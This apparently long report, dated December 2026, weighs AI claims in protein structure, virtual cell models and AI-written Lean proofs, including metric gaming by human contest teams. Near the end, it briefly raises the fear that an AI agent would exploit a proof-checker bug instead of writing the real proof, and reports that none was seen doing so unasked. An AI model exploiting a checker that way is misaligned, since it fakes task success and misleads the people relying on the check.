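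The AlphaFold database replaces the first months of work on many projects. In minutes, a biologist can find out roughly what a protein looks like, which parts are likely to be stable, or where to make a mutation. The database also replaces older modelling methods for proteins that have no relative with a solved structure.

AlphaFold doesn't replace an experiment when the details matter. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental data, where about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. An experimenter can also choose the conditions, for example by solving the structure with a drug or a partner protein attached.

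The original database left out viruses for safety reasons. Han, Narain and colleagues have since added viral proteins from 23 families that matter for human health, along with about 8,000 confident predictions of how pairs of these proteins fit together (*Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*). Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe an even larger open atlas, made with a model called ESMFold2. Additions like the viral pairs will probably be more useful than millions more single structures, because they show how proteins interact, and we still don't know what most proteins in these databases do.

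### Movement, disorder and mutations

Many proteins work by changing shape. AlphaFold 3 typically predicts one static structure of the kind found in the Protein Data Bank, and running it repeatedly does not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. Abramson and colleagues give the example of cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs bind to. Cereblon is open when nothing is attached and closes around the drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

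No single structure would be correct for a disordered region. A low confidence score is useful because it often marks such a region, but biologists can't tell from it what the region does or what shape it takes when it binds to another molecule.

Mutations are difficult for the model because a mutation changes one letter in one sequence, while the table of related sequences may contain thousands of rows and stays almost the same. The model is therefore likely to return nearly the same shape, even if the real protein would fall apart. Even a perfect structure might not reveal the harm. The mutation behind sickle-cell disease barely alters the shape of a single haemoglobin molecule, but it creates a sticky patch that makes the molecules clump together. Some models are built specifically to predict the effects of mutations, and they need their own tests.

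### Drugs that the model has not seen before

The most valuable claim about AlphaFold 3 for drug design is that it predicts where a small molecule sits on a protein. Abramson and colleagues tested this on 428 structures and counted a prediction as correct if the molecule was within 2 Å of its true position. AlphaFold 3 clearly beat Vina, a standard program for fitting molecules into proteins, even though Vina had the advantage of starting from the solved protein structure.

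AlphaFold 3's developers avoided direct leakage by training a version of the model only on structures released before October 2019 and testing it on structures from 2021 or later. But they did not remove test proteins that resembled those in the training data. Many new structures in the Protein Data Bank show a known protein with a slightly different molecule attached, so a model could do well by reproducing the positions of similar molecules in its training data.

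In the 2024 round of CASP, AI predictions for small molecules often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where little similar data existed. This could be because the models rely partly on memorized examples, but unfamiliar cases may also be harder for other reasons.

As with the hospital's chest scans, an overall score can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases. If 80% of the test cases are familiar, and the model gets 80% of those right but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones, its overall score is 68%, but a company working on a new kind of target should expect it to be right 20% of the time.

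In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced that its new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of unfamiliar cases. In the invented example, doubling the accuracy on unfamiliar cases would raise the overall score only from 68% to 72%, but the company would have correct structures for twice as many new targets. The model would still get 60% of new targets wrong.

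Isomorphic ran this comparison itself. A test by outsiders on structures new to every model would be stronger evidence. The open project OpenBind released 717 such structures in August, as Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*. They can now test only models whose training ended before the release.

Besides where a molecule sits on a protein, a chemist needs to know how tightly it binds, whether it also binds to other proteins, and whether it reaches the right tissue. The structure doesn't directly show any of these.

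### Antibodies designed from scratch

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to bind to a particular target, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Companies usually find them by immunising animals or by screening very large collections of candidates. To design one from scratch, a researcher gives a model the structure of the target, and the model generates a design for a new antibody to fit it.

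One measure of success is the hit rate, the share of designs that bind to their targets in laboratory tests. An average hit rate can mislead a company that has only one target. If a model's average is 10% and every design has that same chance, a company that tries 20 designs has an 88% chance of at least one success.

But the model may have a hit rate of 20% on half of all targets and 0% on the other half. Its average is still 10%, yet the company's chance falls to about 49%. The company should therefore also ask what share of targets the model produced at least one working antibody for.

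CASP lists antibody complexes as a major failure area for current AI, but predicting how an antibody binds is a different task from designing one. A designer can choose any antibody that looks promising and needs one success in 20 attempts, while a CASP entrant must predict how a given antibody binds, however difficult it is. There is also less evolutionary evidence to use, because an antibody develops within weeks in one animal and has no long history of matching mutations with its target. AlphaFold 3 often needs many attempts for the same reason, and Abramson and colleagues found that its antibody predictions were still improving after 1,000 runs.

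An antibody that binds its target is an early candidate. It still has to block or activate the target, remain stable, be practical to manufacture and avoid provoking the patient's immune system. Even so, better design could save a company months of screening and produce antibodies for targets that earlier methods couldn't address.

### Verdicts as of December 2026

When AlphaFold 2 won the CASP competition in 2020, the assessor Andrei Lupas predicted it would change medicine, research, bioengineering and "everything". The expectations in this table come from public statements like that one, not surveys, so the verdicts are tentative.

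| Level | Claim | Audience and date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI predicts the shape of most single proteins about as well as an experiment | General public, 2026 | Appropriately hyped |
| Capability | AI predicts how a new drug binds to an unfamiliar protein | Drug investors, 2026 | Overhyped |
| Usefulness | Biologists study proteins they would otherwise have neglected | Funders who judge AlphaFold by new drugs, 2030 | Underhyped |
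| Impact | Patients get more new medicines | General public, 2030 | Overhyped |
| Impact | Patients get more new medicines | General public, 2045 | Too uncertain to call |

The verdict for 2030 follows from how long drugs take to develop. Hill and Stein looked for an early sign of impact in a public database of experiments that test whether molecules bind to proteins. They found no increase in experiments on proteins that had gained their first structure from AlphaFold. The data were too noisy to rule out a moderate increase, and drug companies keep many such experiments secret. Even if a company started a 12-year programme on one of these proteins in 2027, the drug would not reach patients until 2039.

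Hill and Stein suggest that a structure alone isn't enough to start a drug programme, because a company first needs to know what the protein does and how it contributes to disease. The growth in basic research may be supplying that knowledge. They cite an estimate that up to 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets, and that approved drugs target about 15% of them. If the new research leads companies to target many of the others, Rodriques's verdict of "underhyped" will look right by 2045. A steady rise in binding experiments on these other proteins before 2030 would be the first good evidence for that verdict.

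### Why this problem was favourable

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists have deposited them since the 1970s. Since the 1990s, they have had to do so before publishing. When AlphaFold 2 came out, the archive held structures for about 100,000 different proteins. At $100,000 each, these had cost around $10 billion to solve. The blogger couteiral estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that the computing needed to train AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 in 2026 prices. Even allowing for salaries and failed attempts, which this estimate leaves out, the data cost far more than the training.

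DNA sequencing supplied a second archive, hundreds of millions of sequences that contain evolutionary clues to protein structure. General-purpose AI depends on these archives too. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to predict structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search the databases, but their accuracy fell sharply when they couldn't.

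The problem also had a clear score. Most proteins have a main shape that different laboratories can agree on, so a single number, GDT_TS, could measure whether a method had improved. Because CASP was blind, researchers could trust an improvement as soon as it appeared. In 2020 this convinced the field within days that AlphaFold 2 worked.

Few other problems in biology have all of these advantages. RNA structure prediction has a clear score and a blind contest but far fewer solved structures, and AI usually did no better than older methods in CASP's 2024 round. To judge predictions for moving proteins, the organisers have to score a range of shapes, often against imprecise measurements. Much of the best data on drug binding belongs to companies that don't share it. Cells are harder still, since the same cell type can respond differently in two laboratories. Researchers who want to repeat CASP's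 success with cells first have to agree on what a correct prediction is.

A funder can create some of these conditions by paying for measurements that companies won't publish, requiring grant holders to deposit their data in a standard format, and holding back part of each new dataset for a blind test. It took about fifty years for the Protein Data Bank to make AlphaFold 2 possible, but the archive was useful to biologists for most of that time, so a similar one could be worth building even if no AI breakthrough followed.

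## Virtual cell models

A complete virtual cell would be a simulation that biologists could experiment on as they would a living cell. They could add a drug or switch off a gene, then watch the cell move, divide or die. Nobody has built one, and current models mostly predict changes in gene activity.

Gene activity is the number of RNA copies a cell makes from each of its roughly 20,000 genes. It leaves out the cell's proteins, shape and surroundings, and a single measurement also leaves out how the cell changes over time. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, describes a white blood cell that keeps correcting its course as it chases bacteria. The best method for studying that cell kills it and measures 20,000 variables once. In practice, researchers treat the genes active at the moment of measurement as the cell's state, a definition that Plesa says "has shrunk to fit the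 instruments".

Rodriques objected to the name because it suggests a complete simulation of a cell. A funder who hears it may expect the model to predict whether a drug will damage a patient's liver. A model that predicts RNA levels in a line of leukaemia cells can't do that, however accurate it is. Nearly all the published studies test the narrower claim that a model can predict the result of one kind of experiment.

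### The experiment that the models imitate

The experiment is called Perturb-seq. It combines a screen of many perturbations in one pool of cells with a reading of the RNA in each cell, as *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) describes. A typical version works like this:

1. Researchers take a line of cells and add a disabled form of the CRISPR protein. It can sit on a gene and turn it down without cutting the DNA, a technique called CRISPR interference.
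2. They give each cell a guide, a short piece of RNA that directs the protein to one gene. Cells in the same dish receive different guides. Some guides have no target, and the cells that receive them are the controls.
3. After a few days, they read the RNA in every cell and identify its guide.
4. For each gene they turned down, they average the cells that received its guide and subtract the average of the controls. The result is a list of shifts, one for each measured gene.

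Measuring a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after an intervention. Researchers instead compare groups of cells, and each group must be large because the RNA counts from a single cell are noisy.

A reliable model could predict the effects of far more perturbations than laboratories can test. Human genes form about 200 million possible pairs, and the same pair can behave differently in every cell type. Some cells are also difficult or impossible to perturb, such as rare cell types and diseased cells that don't grow properly outside the body.

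State, a model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in June 2025, has two parts. Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026) describes both as transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The first part, trained on 167 million unperturbed cells, converts a cell's RNA counts into a shorter list of numbers that represents the cell. The second, trained on more than 100 million perturbed cells from 70 cell lines, predicts how that representation shifts when researchers turn down a gene or add a drug. State makes this prediction for a set of cells at a time, which suits experiments that don't measure the same cell before and after a perturbation.

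### Simple baselines did as well

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, Nature Methods, August 2025) is the best-known test of such models. It compared seven of them with methods that take a few lines of code. Five (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were foundation models, which researchers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to particular tasks. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were smaller neural networks.

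One task was to predict the effect of changing the activity of two genes at once. The data came from leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The second task, which used three more datasets, was to predict the effect of reducing a gene's activity when the training data included no perturbation of that gene.

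| Baseline | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | For two genes, the sum of their separate effects | Clearly smaller error than all seven models |
| No change | The same gene activity as in the control cells | No model was better at finding pairs with surprising effects |
| Mean | For a new gene, the average of all perturbations in the training data | No neural network beat it consistently |
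| Linear | For a new gene, a linear formula fitted to the training data | No neural network beat it consistently |

The method in the second row always predicts no change, but it can still find surprises because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues defined a surprise as a departure from the additive prediction. If one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 2 and another raises it by 1, the additive prediction is 3. The no-change method predicts 0, which counts as a forecast that the pair's effect will fall short of the sum. This forecast was often right, because such shortfalls were almost four times as common in the data as effects larger than the sum.

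For most genes, the neural networks scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction for every perturbation, so a laboratory can't use them to choose between two experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that they ran the models badly. They also found a reason earlier results had looked better. The linear baseline in the paper that introduced scGPT seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. McGreivy and Hakim found similarly weak baselines in fluid simulation.

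A linear model that had learned from perturbations in a different cell line beat all the other methods on unseen genes. Training on millions of unperturbed cells helped only a little more than using random numbers. This suggests that the models were limited more by a lack of the right data than by their size.

The test did not include State. *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* (Alwani and Wang, 2026) tested whether predictions from State and three other models could reveal which genes control which. The score combined the share of real links found with the share of reported links that were real, with 1 being perfect. GEARS, CPA and Geneformer did not significantly beat a linear model trained only on control cells. State clearly did, but it scored 0.46 and missed more than half of the real links.

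### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Many developers replied that the tests had used the wrong scores. A small example shows why the choice of score matters. Two knockdowns, A and B, each affect one of two measured genes, with true shifts of (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B.

| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Mean absolute error | Can it tell A from B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the average | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | No |
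| Exaggerates | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | 2 | Yes, perfectly |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and true shifts. For A, the first model is off by 1 on both genes, so its error is 1. The second is off by 4 on one gene and 0 on the other, so its error is 2.

By this score, the average is twice as good. But a biologist who wants to raise the activity of the first gene can learn to choose A only from the second model. If a few experiments show that the real effects are a third as large as that model predicts, dividing its predictions by three gives the exact answer. Rescaling the average, (1, 1), doesn't help, because it is the same for A and B. The second model would be worse only for someone who needed to know the size of the effect and had no measurements to correct it with.

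Real data add another problem, because most knockdowns change few genes. Suppose a knockdown shifts 20 of 1,000 genes by 1 unit each, and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 affects all 1,000. Predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 0.11, and a perfect prediction gives 0.09. A model that finds all 20 shifts but adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 to every gene has a mean squared error of 0.1125, slightly worse than predicting no change.

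In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) call such a score poorly calibrated because it barely separates a good prediction from an uninformative one. They checked 13 scores on 14 datasets, using controls that should do well and controls that should do badly. Mean squared error often failed the check, while scores based on ranking or weighted toward the genes that changed passed. On those scores, neural networks beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive one. Samedan reported that Shift Bioscience, the company behind the study, presented the result as evidence that virtual cells can help find drug targets.

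The weighted scores can fail to penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that did not change. In the example with 1,000 genes, scoring only the 20 that changed gives the good model an error of 0.1125 and the no-change baseline an error of 1.09. But a model that predicted a shift of 1 for all 1,000 genes would get 0.09, the same as a perfect prediction. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) object in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that such a selection contains no negative examples. Their original study had also tried scoring only the genes that changed most, and the additive baseline still performed best.

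The scores explain part of the disagreement, but probably not why the additive baseline was so hard to beat. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest that researchers also predict outcomes that biologists care about directly, such as how fast cells multiply or whether immune cells become exhausted.

### Larger datasets and known gene networks

A stronger reply came in February 2026 from GenBio AI, a company that builds biological foundation models. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models. They also saw no clear benefit from foundation models on the leukaemia data that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used for gene pairs. But they did see a benefit on a larger dataset with about 2,000 knockdowns in each of four cell lines, still using a simple error score.

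The best single source of information was a network of known interactions between genes. To predict the effect of turning down a new gene, a simple method uses the network to find the most similar genes that researchers have already turned down and averages their measured effects. In one cell line, this closed 77% of the gap between the mean baseline and the experiment's estimated error, which is the best any model can achieve. More complicated prediction methods did no better.

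Cole and colleagues then combined many sources in one neural network. It reached the experimental limit in two of the four cell lines and closed 86% and 53% of the gap to that limit in the other two. This is good evidence that a model can predict the average effect of a new knockdown in a cell line with plenty of data.

This result is weaker evidence for virtual cells in general, because each model had already learned from many knockdowns in the same cell line. The dataset also covers essential genes, which cells need to survive. Many of these genes work together in the same molecular machinery, so data on the others is probably unusually informative about a new one. For unseen drugs, no input convincingly beat the baselines at predicting the size of the shifts, although some helped predict which genes would change. A drug can act on several proteins at once, and the number of possible molecules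 far exceeds the number of genes.

The two studies' results are more alike than their titles suggest. In both, foundation models trained on unperturbed cells added less than other information did, and simple methods worked well with the right data. Part of the disagreement is over the term "foundation model", which Cole and colleagues also apply to models built from gene networks and written descriptions of genes.

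Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports the result in its title on four datasets, where the task was to predict a known treatment's effect in a new group of cells. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing scores to suit the intended use.

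### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

Developers who choose their own data and metrics can nearly always find a test that favours their model. Arc Institute therefore started the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual contest modelled on CASP, to find out whether a model could substitute for a real Perturb-seq experiment.

For the first contest, Arc reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. It released part of the data for training, asked entrants to predict the rest, and used three scores to judge the predictions. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, and over 300 made a final submission, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025).

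| Score | What it measures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation discrimination | Whether each prediction is closer to its own true result than to the results of other knockdowns | Teams could improve it by making all their predictions larger |
| Differential expression | Whether the model names the right genes as more or less active | Some teams inflated it by changing the data format |
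| Mean absolute error | The average error over all genes | Almost all models did worse than the baseline |

The rules did not penalize models for doing worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The leading teams therefore concentrated on the other two scores, and their models came to resemble the one that predicts (6, 0) and (0, 6).

Exaggerating the predictions could even raise the discrimination score. Suppose the true shifts are (4, 0) for knockdown A and (0, 1) for knockdown B, and a model underestimates the first, predicting (1, 0) and (0, 1). If distance is the sum of the differences over both genes, the prediction for A is 3 away from the true shift for A but only 2 away from the true shift for B, so it counts as a mistake. If the team multiplies both predictions by six, the prediction for A becomes (6, 0), which is 2 away from A and 7 away from B. The prediction for B becomes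 (0, 6), which is still closer to B than to A. The model now discriminates perfectly, although the team has learned nothing about the cell and the mean absolute error has risen from 0.75 to 1.75.

Other tricks had no connection with biology. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by a participant named Chu, describes how teams submitted control cells as raw counts and perturbed cells as logarithms. A gene with 50 RNA copies in both groups might then appear as 50 in one and about 4 in the other, which looks like a huge drop. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, by gmdbioinformatics, reports that random data transformed in such ways sometimes outscored the top models.

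Arc Institute argues that these tricks weren't enough to win, because the best teams still needed real biological signal to identify the right genes. The winner, BioMap Research, combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team reported that purely AI-based approaches didn't consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three scores. Another team came 14th with a light model that trained in minutes, according to pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*.

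Noise makes the average very hard to beat on mean absolute error, so the models may have learned something despite their poor results on that score. But the contest could not show that a model can replace the experiment. A biologist given (6, 0) instead of (2, 0) would have the right gene but the wrong effect size.

### The 2026 Challenge

The second contest, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), was harder. Arc reduced the activity of genes in six cell lines, three for a public leaderboard and three for the final test, and released no training set. Entrants received only measurements of the unperturbed cells and a list of genes, but they could train on any other data, including their own. Arc replaced the three scores with a combination of six to make it harder to win by exploiting a single score.

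Arc announced the winners in November. The scores below come from DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

| Place | Team | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencers | 0.4399 | Statistical weighting of past experiments, with the company's own atlas of more than 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets and no pretrained foundation model |
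| 3 | Xaira Therapeutics, an AI drug company | 0.3263 | A foundation model combined with measured knockdowns, then corrected statistically |

DeepTech's headline says that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find the answers. The teams started from knockdowns that researchers had already measured in other cell lines and adjusted the results to suit the new cells, which the rules allowed. They did not run the test experiments in a laboratory and copy the results, as a reader could take the headline to mean. The headline is also slightly too strong, because the seventh team has not fully disclosed its method.

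There was plenty of data for this approach. Of the 300 genes in the final test, 277 already appeared in public knockdown data from one leukaemia cell line, and 298 in data from two other cell lines. The contest therefore tested whether a model could transfer known effects to a new cell type. The 2025 contest had tested new genes in a familiar cell type. A model could do well at either task and still fail when both the gene and the cell type are new.

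Biologists who study a rare cell type would also borrow measurements from other cell lines, so doing this isn't data leakage. But it changes the baseline to copying each gene's measured effect from another cell line, and a score of 0.4399 means little until someone compares it with the score for copying. David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory committee, said at the award event that current models don't yet add much information beyond real measurements from another line, though he gave no figure.

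Arc's analysis of the leading models on the public leaderboard supports him. When the same gene was turned down in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the models' predictions had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but not enough about how cell types differ. Noise could explain part of the gap, because it makes measured responses look less alike than they really are.

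The models also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if those 500 included all 44, more than 90% of the predictions would be wrong. Accuracy fell further in a brain cancer line where knockdowns changed far more genes than in the other two test lines.

In the title of its press release, Illumina (2026) credits its atlas for its result. The company sells the machines that produce such data, so it has an interest in that explanation, but its lead over second place was five times the gap between second and seventh. FlowState's result shows that careful work with public data can also produce a strong result. Neither result supports the idea that a larger foundation model is enough by itself.

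### Choosing experiments

Like the drug model that was wrong about 180 of 200 compounds, a virtual cell with many errors can still help a laboratory choose what to test first.

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind introduced CellGemma, an open model that predicts how human cells respond to candidate treatments (Azizi and Barral, 2026, *CellGemma*). Some cancer therapies use immune cells that recognise a marker on the tumour, but they fail if the tumour shows too little of it. Google used CellGemma to search nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs for ways to increase one such marker, then tested predictions in the laboratory. Ortiz (2026) calls the results promising in *New Google open model speeds cancer research*. To know how much work CellGemma saves, a laboratory would have to compare the success rate of the model's suggestions with that of suggestions from a gene network or an experienced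 biologist.

Google also reports that CellGemma was the only model in its study to beat the population average on all 32 evaluations, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind announces CellGemma for cellular response prediction* (2026). If so, it is a real improvement, but every other model in the comparison still failed to beat the average on at least one evaluation in December 2026. The average is also an easier baseline than measurements from another cell line, which the leading teams in the Challenge started from.

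### Verdict as of December 2026

Expectations remain high. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced in October that a group including Biohub, a research organisation, the US Department of Energy and Google DeepMind was committing $1.8 billion to data for training predictive models of biology. The total appears to include datasets on which the US government had already spent more than $500 million, so the new money is probably less. The funding is also weak evidence of confidence in today's models, because biologists could use the data without them. The studies of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the data are worth paying for, especially if they cover perturbations in many types of cell.

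Virtual cells are overhyped among funders and members of the public who expect a model to replace experiments on unfamiliar cells by 2030. Rodriques's December 2025 verdict has held up well. But biologists who read only that simple baselines outperformed the models, and concluded that the models are useless, slightly underestimate them. In well-studied cell lines, models can now predict the effects of many new knockdowns about as accurately as the experiment allows.

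The overhyped verdict should change if a model learns what is specific to a new cell line. Suppose turning down one gene lowers another gene's activity by 3 units in every line measured so far, but by only 1 unit in the new line. Copying the earlier results predicts 3, while a useful model would predict close to 1. If a model in a future Challenge closed at least half the gap in accuracy between the best copying method and a repeat of the experiment, in all three final cell lines, it would be reasonable to expect models to replace this one experiment by 2030. The claim that a model can simulate the whole cell would need separate evidence.

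## AI-written mathematical proofs, or vibe proving

Biologists have to run an experiment to find out whether a virtual cell model is right, whereas mathematicians only have to check each step of a proof. A computer can do this if somebody writes the proof in Lean. This makes AI's capability easier to judge in mathematics than in biology, but its usefulness is harder to judge, because a correct proof of a famous statement may not change anything people do.

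"Vibe proving" can mean asking a chatbot for a proof in ordinary language, which an expert then has to check line by line. It can also mean having an AI model write the proof in Lean, so that people need to check only the theorem's statement.

### Proofs in ordinary language

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, described asking chatbots whether a technical conjecture was true. They often replied with a clearly written argument that tended to be correct on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of research. Every model she tried wrongly applied a piece of theory about ordinary categories, a very general kind of mathematical structure, to an infinite-dimensional kind.

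Such errors take up a lot of experts' time even if experts catch all of them. Suppose a journal receives 100 AI-written proofs, ten of them correct, and a referee needs eight hours to check each one. The journal then needs 80 hours of expert time for every proof it accepts.

In *Discussion*, an online debate among Lean users, Buzzard (2025) shared a slide from one of Riehl's talks. She proposed that mathematicians should accept an AI-generated argument as a proof only after a program such as Lean has checked it. She defended deliberately holding AI to a higher standard than people. Somebody can often fill a gap in a human proof, and the theorem is often true even if the written proof contains a mistake.

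Timothy Chow, another participant, replied that the rule would encourage people to lie about using AI, because those who admitted it would face months of work in Lean. Two mathematicians had recently struggled for days to write a Lean proof of a fact so simple that an ordinary paper would not prove it. Chow concluded that beginners would not be able to put entire papers into Lean in the near future.

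That was in November 2025. A year later, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Chow's objection was reasonable when he made it, but it depended on the difficulty of verification, which has since fallen sharply.

### What a Lean check guarantees

The following three lines of Lean, adapted from an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), look like Fermat's Last Theorem:

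```
import Mathlib
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that experts have vetted. The second names the statement. The third is the claim that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is greater than 2, then xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

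Lean accepts these lines because they only make a statement and don't prove it. It would reject any attempted proof, which would reveal this mistake, but a different mistake might go unnoticed. If the author accidentally added the condition z < x, then xᵏ alone would be larger than zᵏ, so the statement would be true and very easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, and the author could honestly announce a Lean-checked theorem that had almost nothing to do with Fermat's.

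A Lean check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, provided the checking program works. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered the main theorem. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

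Checking a theorem's statement can itself be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which AI wrote. In mid-November, Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false.

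The kernel, the program that checks the proof, can also have bugs. AI tools have become very good at finding them, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to reports on two rounds of kernel bugs from August. Some people feared that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent try this unless asked to. The usual protection is to check the proof with several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

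### What people expected

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. In a parallel test, publicly available models produced no completely correct solutions.

Riehl thought the comparison with the students was unfair, because AI models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate best. She also doubted that the result showed much about research, where a single problem can take years.

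In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. This was a useful literature search, but the announcement failed the novelty check.

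By January 2026, according to the history on the Lean website, people working with AI had proved Erdős problems that really had been open and had produced Lean versions of the proofs. So anyone who had concluded that AI could not solve Erdős problems was soon wrong as well.

First Proof, launched in February 2026, was closer to a blind test because eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research without publishing the answers. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt's estimate that AI solved six to eight of them, counting every team's attempts. But the models also produced a lot of confident nonsense, OpenAI did not know which of its solutions were right, and only one solution had a credible Lean version.

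Published judgements from this period put the larger achievements well into the future. Riehl concluded, in an article reprinted in Scientific American's November 2025 issue, that computer-verifiable AI proofs were not quite there yet. Bessis quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as expecting AI to become much better than people at mathematics "maybe in the next 10 years or so". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that as late as July 2026, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s.

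### The proofs of autumn 2026

Between September and November, AI helped prove at least five results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. Four of them concern Millennium Prize Problems, the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

| Result and date | What people did | What AI did | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force, 8 September | OpenAI staff chose the problem and directed the agents | About 10,000 agents found the proof | Lean |
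| Local smoothing conjecture, 26 October | Earlier mathematicians posed it and worked out what would follow from it | OpenAI's models found the proof | Lean |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, 26 October | Earlier researchers did the work on which the proof rests | OpenAI's AI found the proof | Computer check and five outside experts |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force, 20 November | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster led the work | They used AI heavily throughout | Lean |
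| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Alpöge chose the approach and guided the early work | Claude found much of the argument | Lean and several independent checkers |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. A solver may add a smooth outside force that stirs the fluid. This force always stays finite, so any infinite speed must come from the fluid's response.

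According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved one of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran on a model that the public could not use. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify the Lean version. They produced about 130 billion tokens (words and parts of words) on this problem. At the public GPT-6 Astra price that Willison uses, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the cost of the internal model.

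OpenAI set its agents to work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Even a rumour like this is useful information, because it suggests that a problem can now be solved. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using AI from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI denied seeing their work but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. If the data did help, the result would be weaker evidence of what the agents can do alone.

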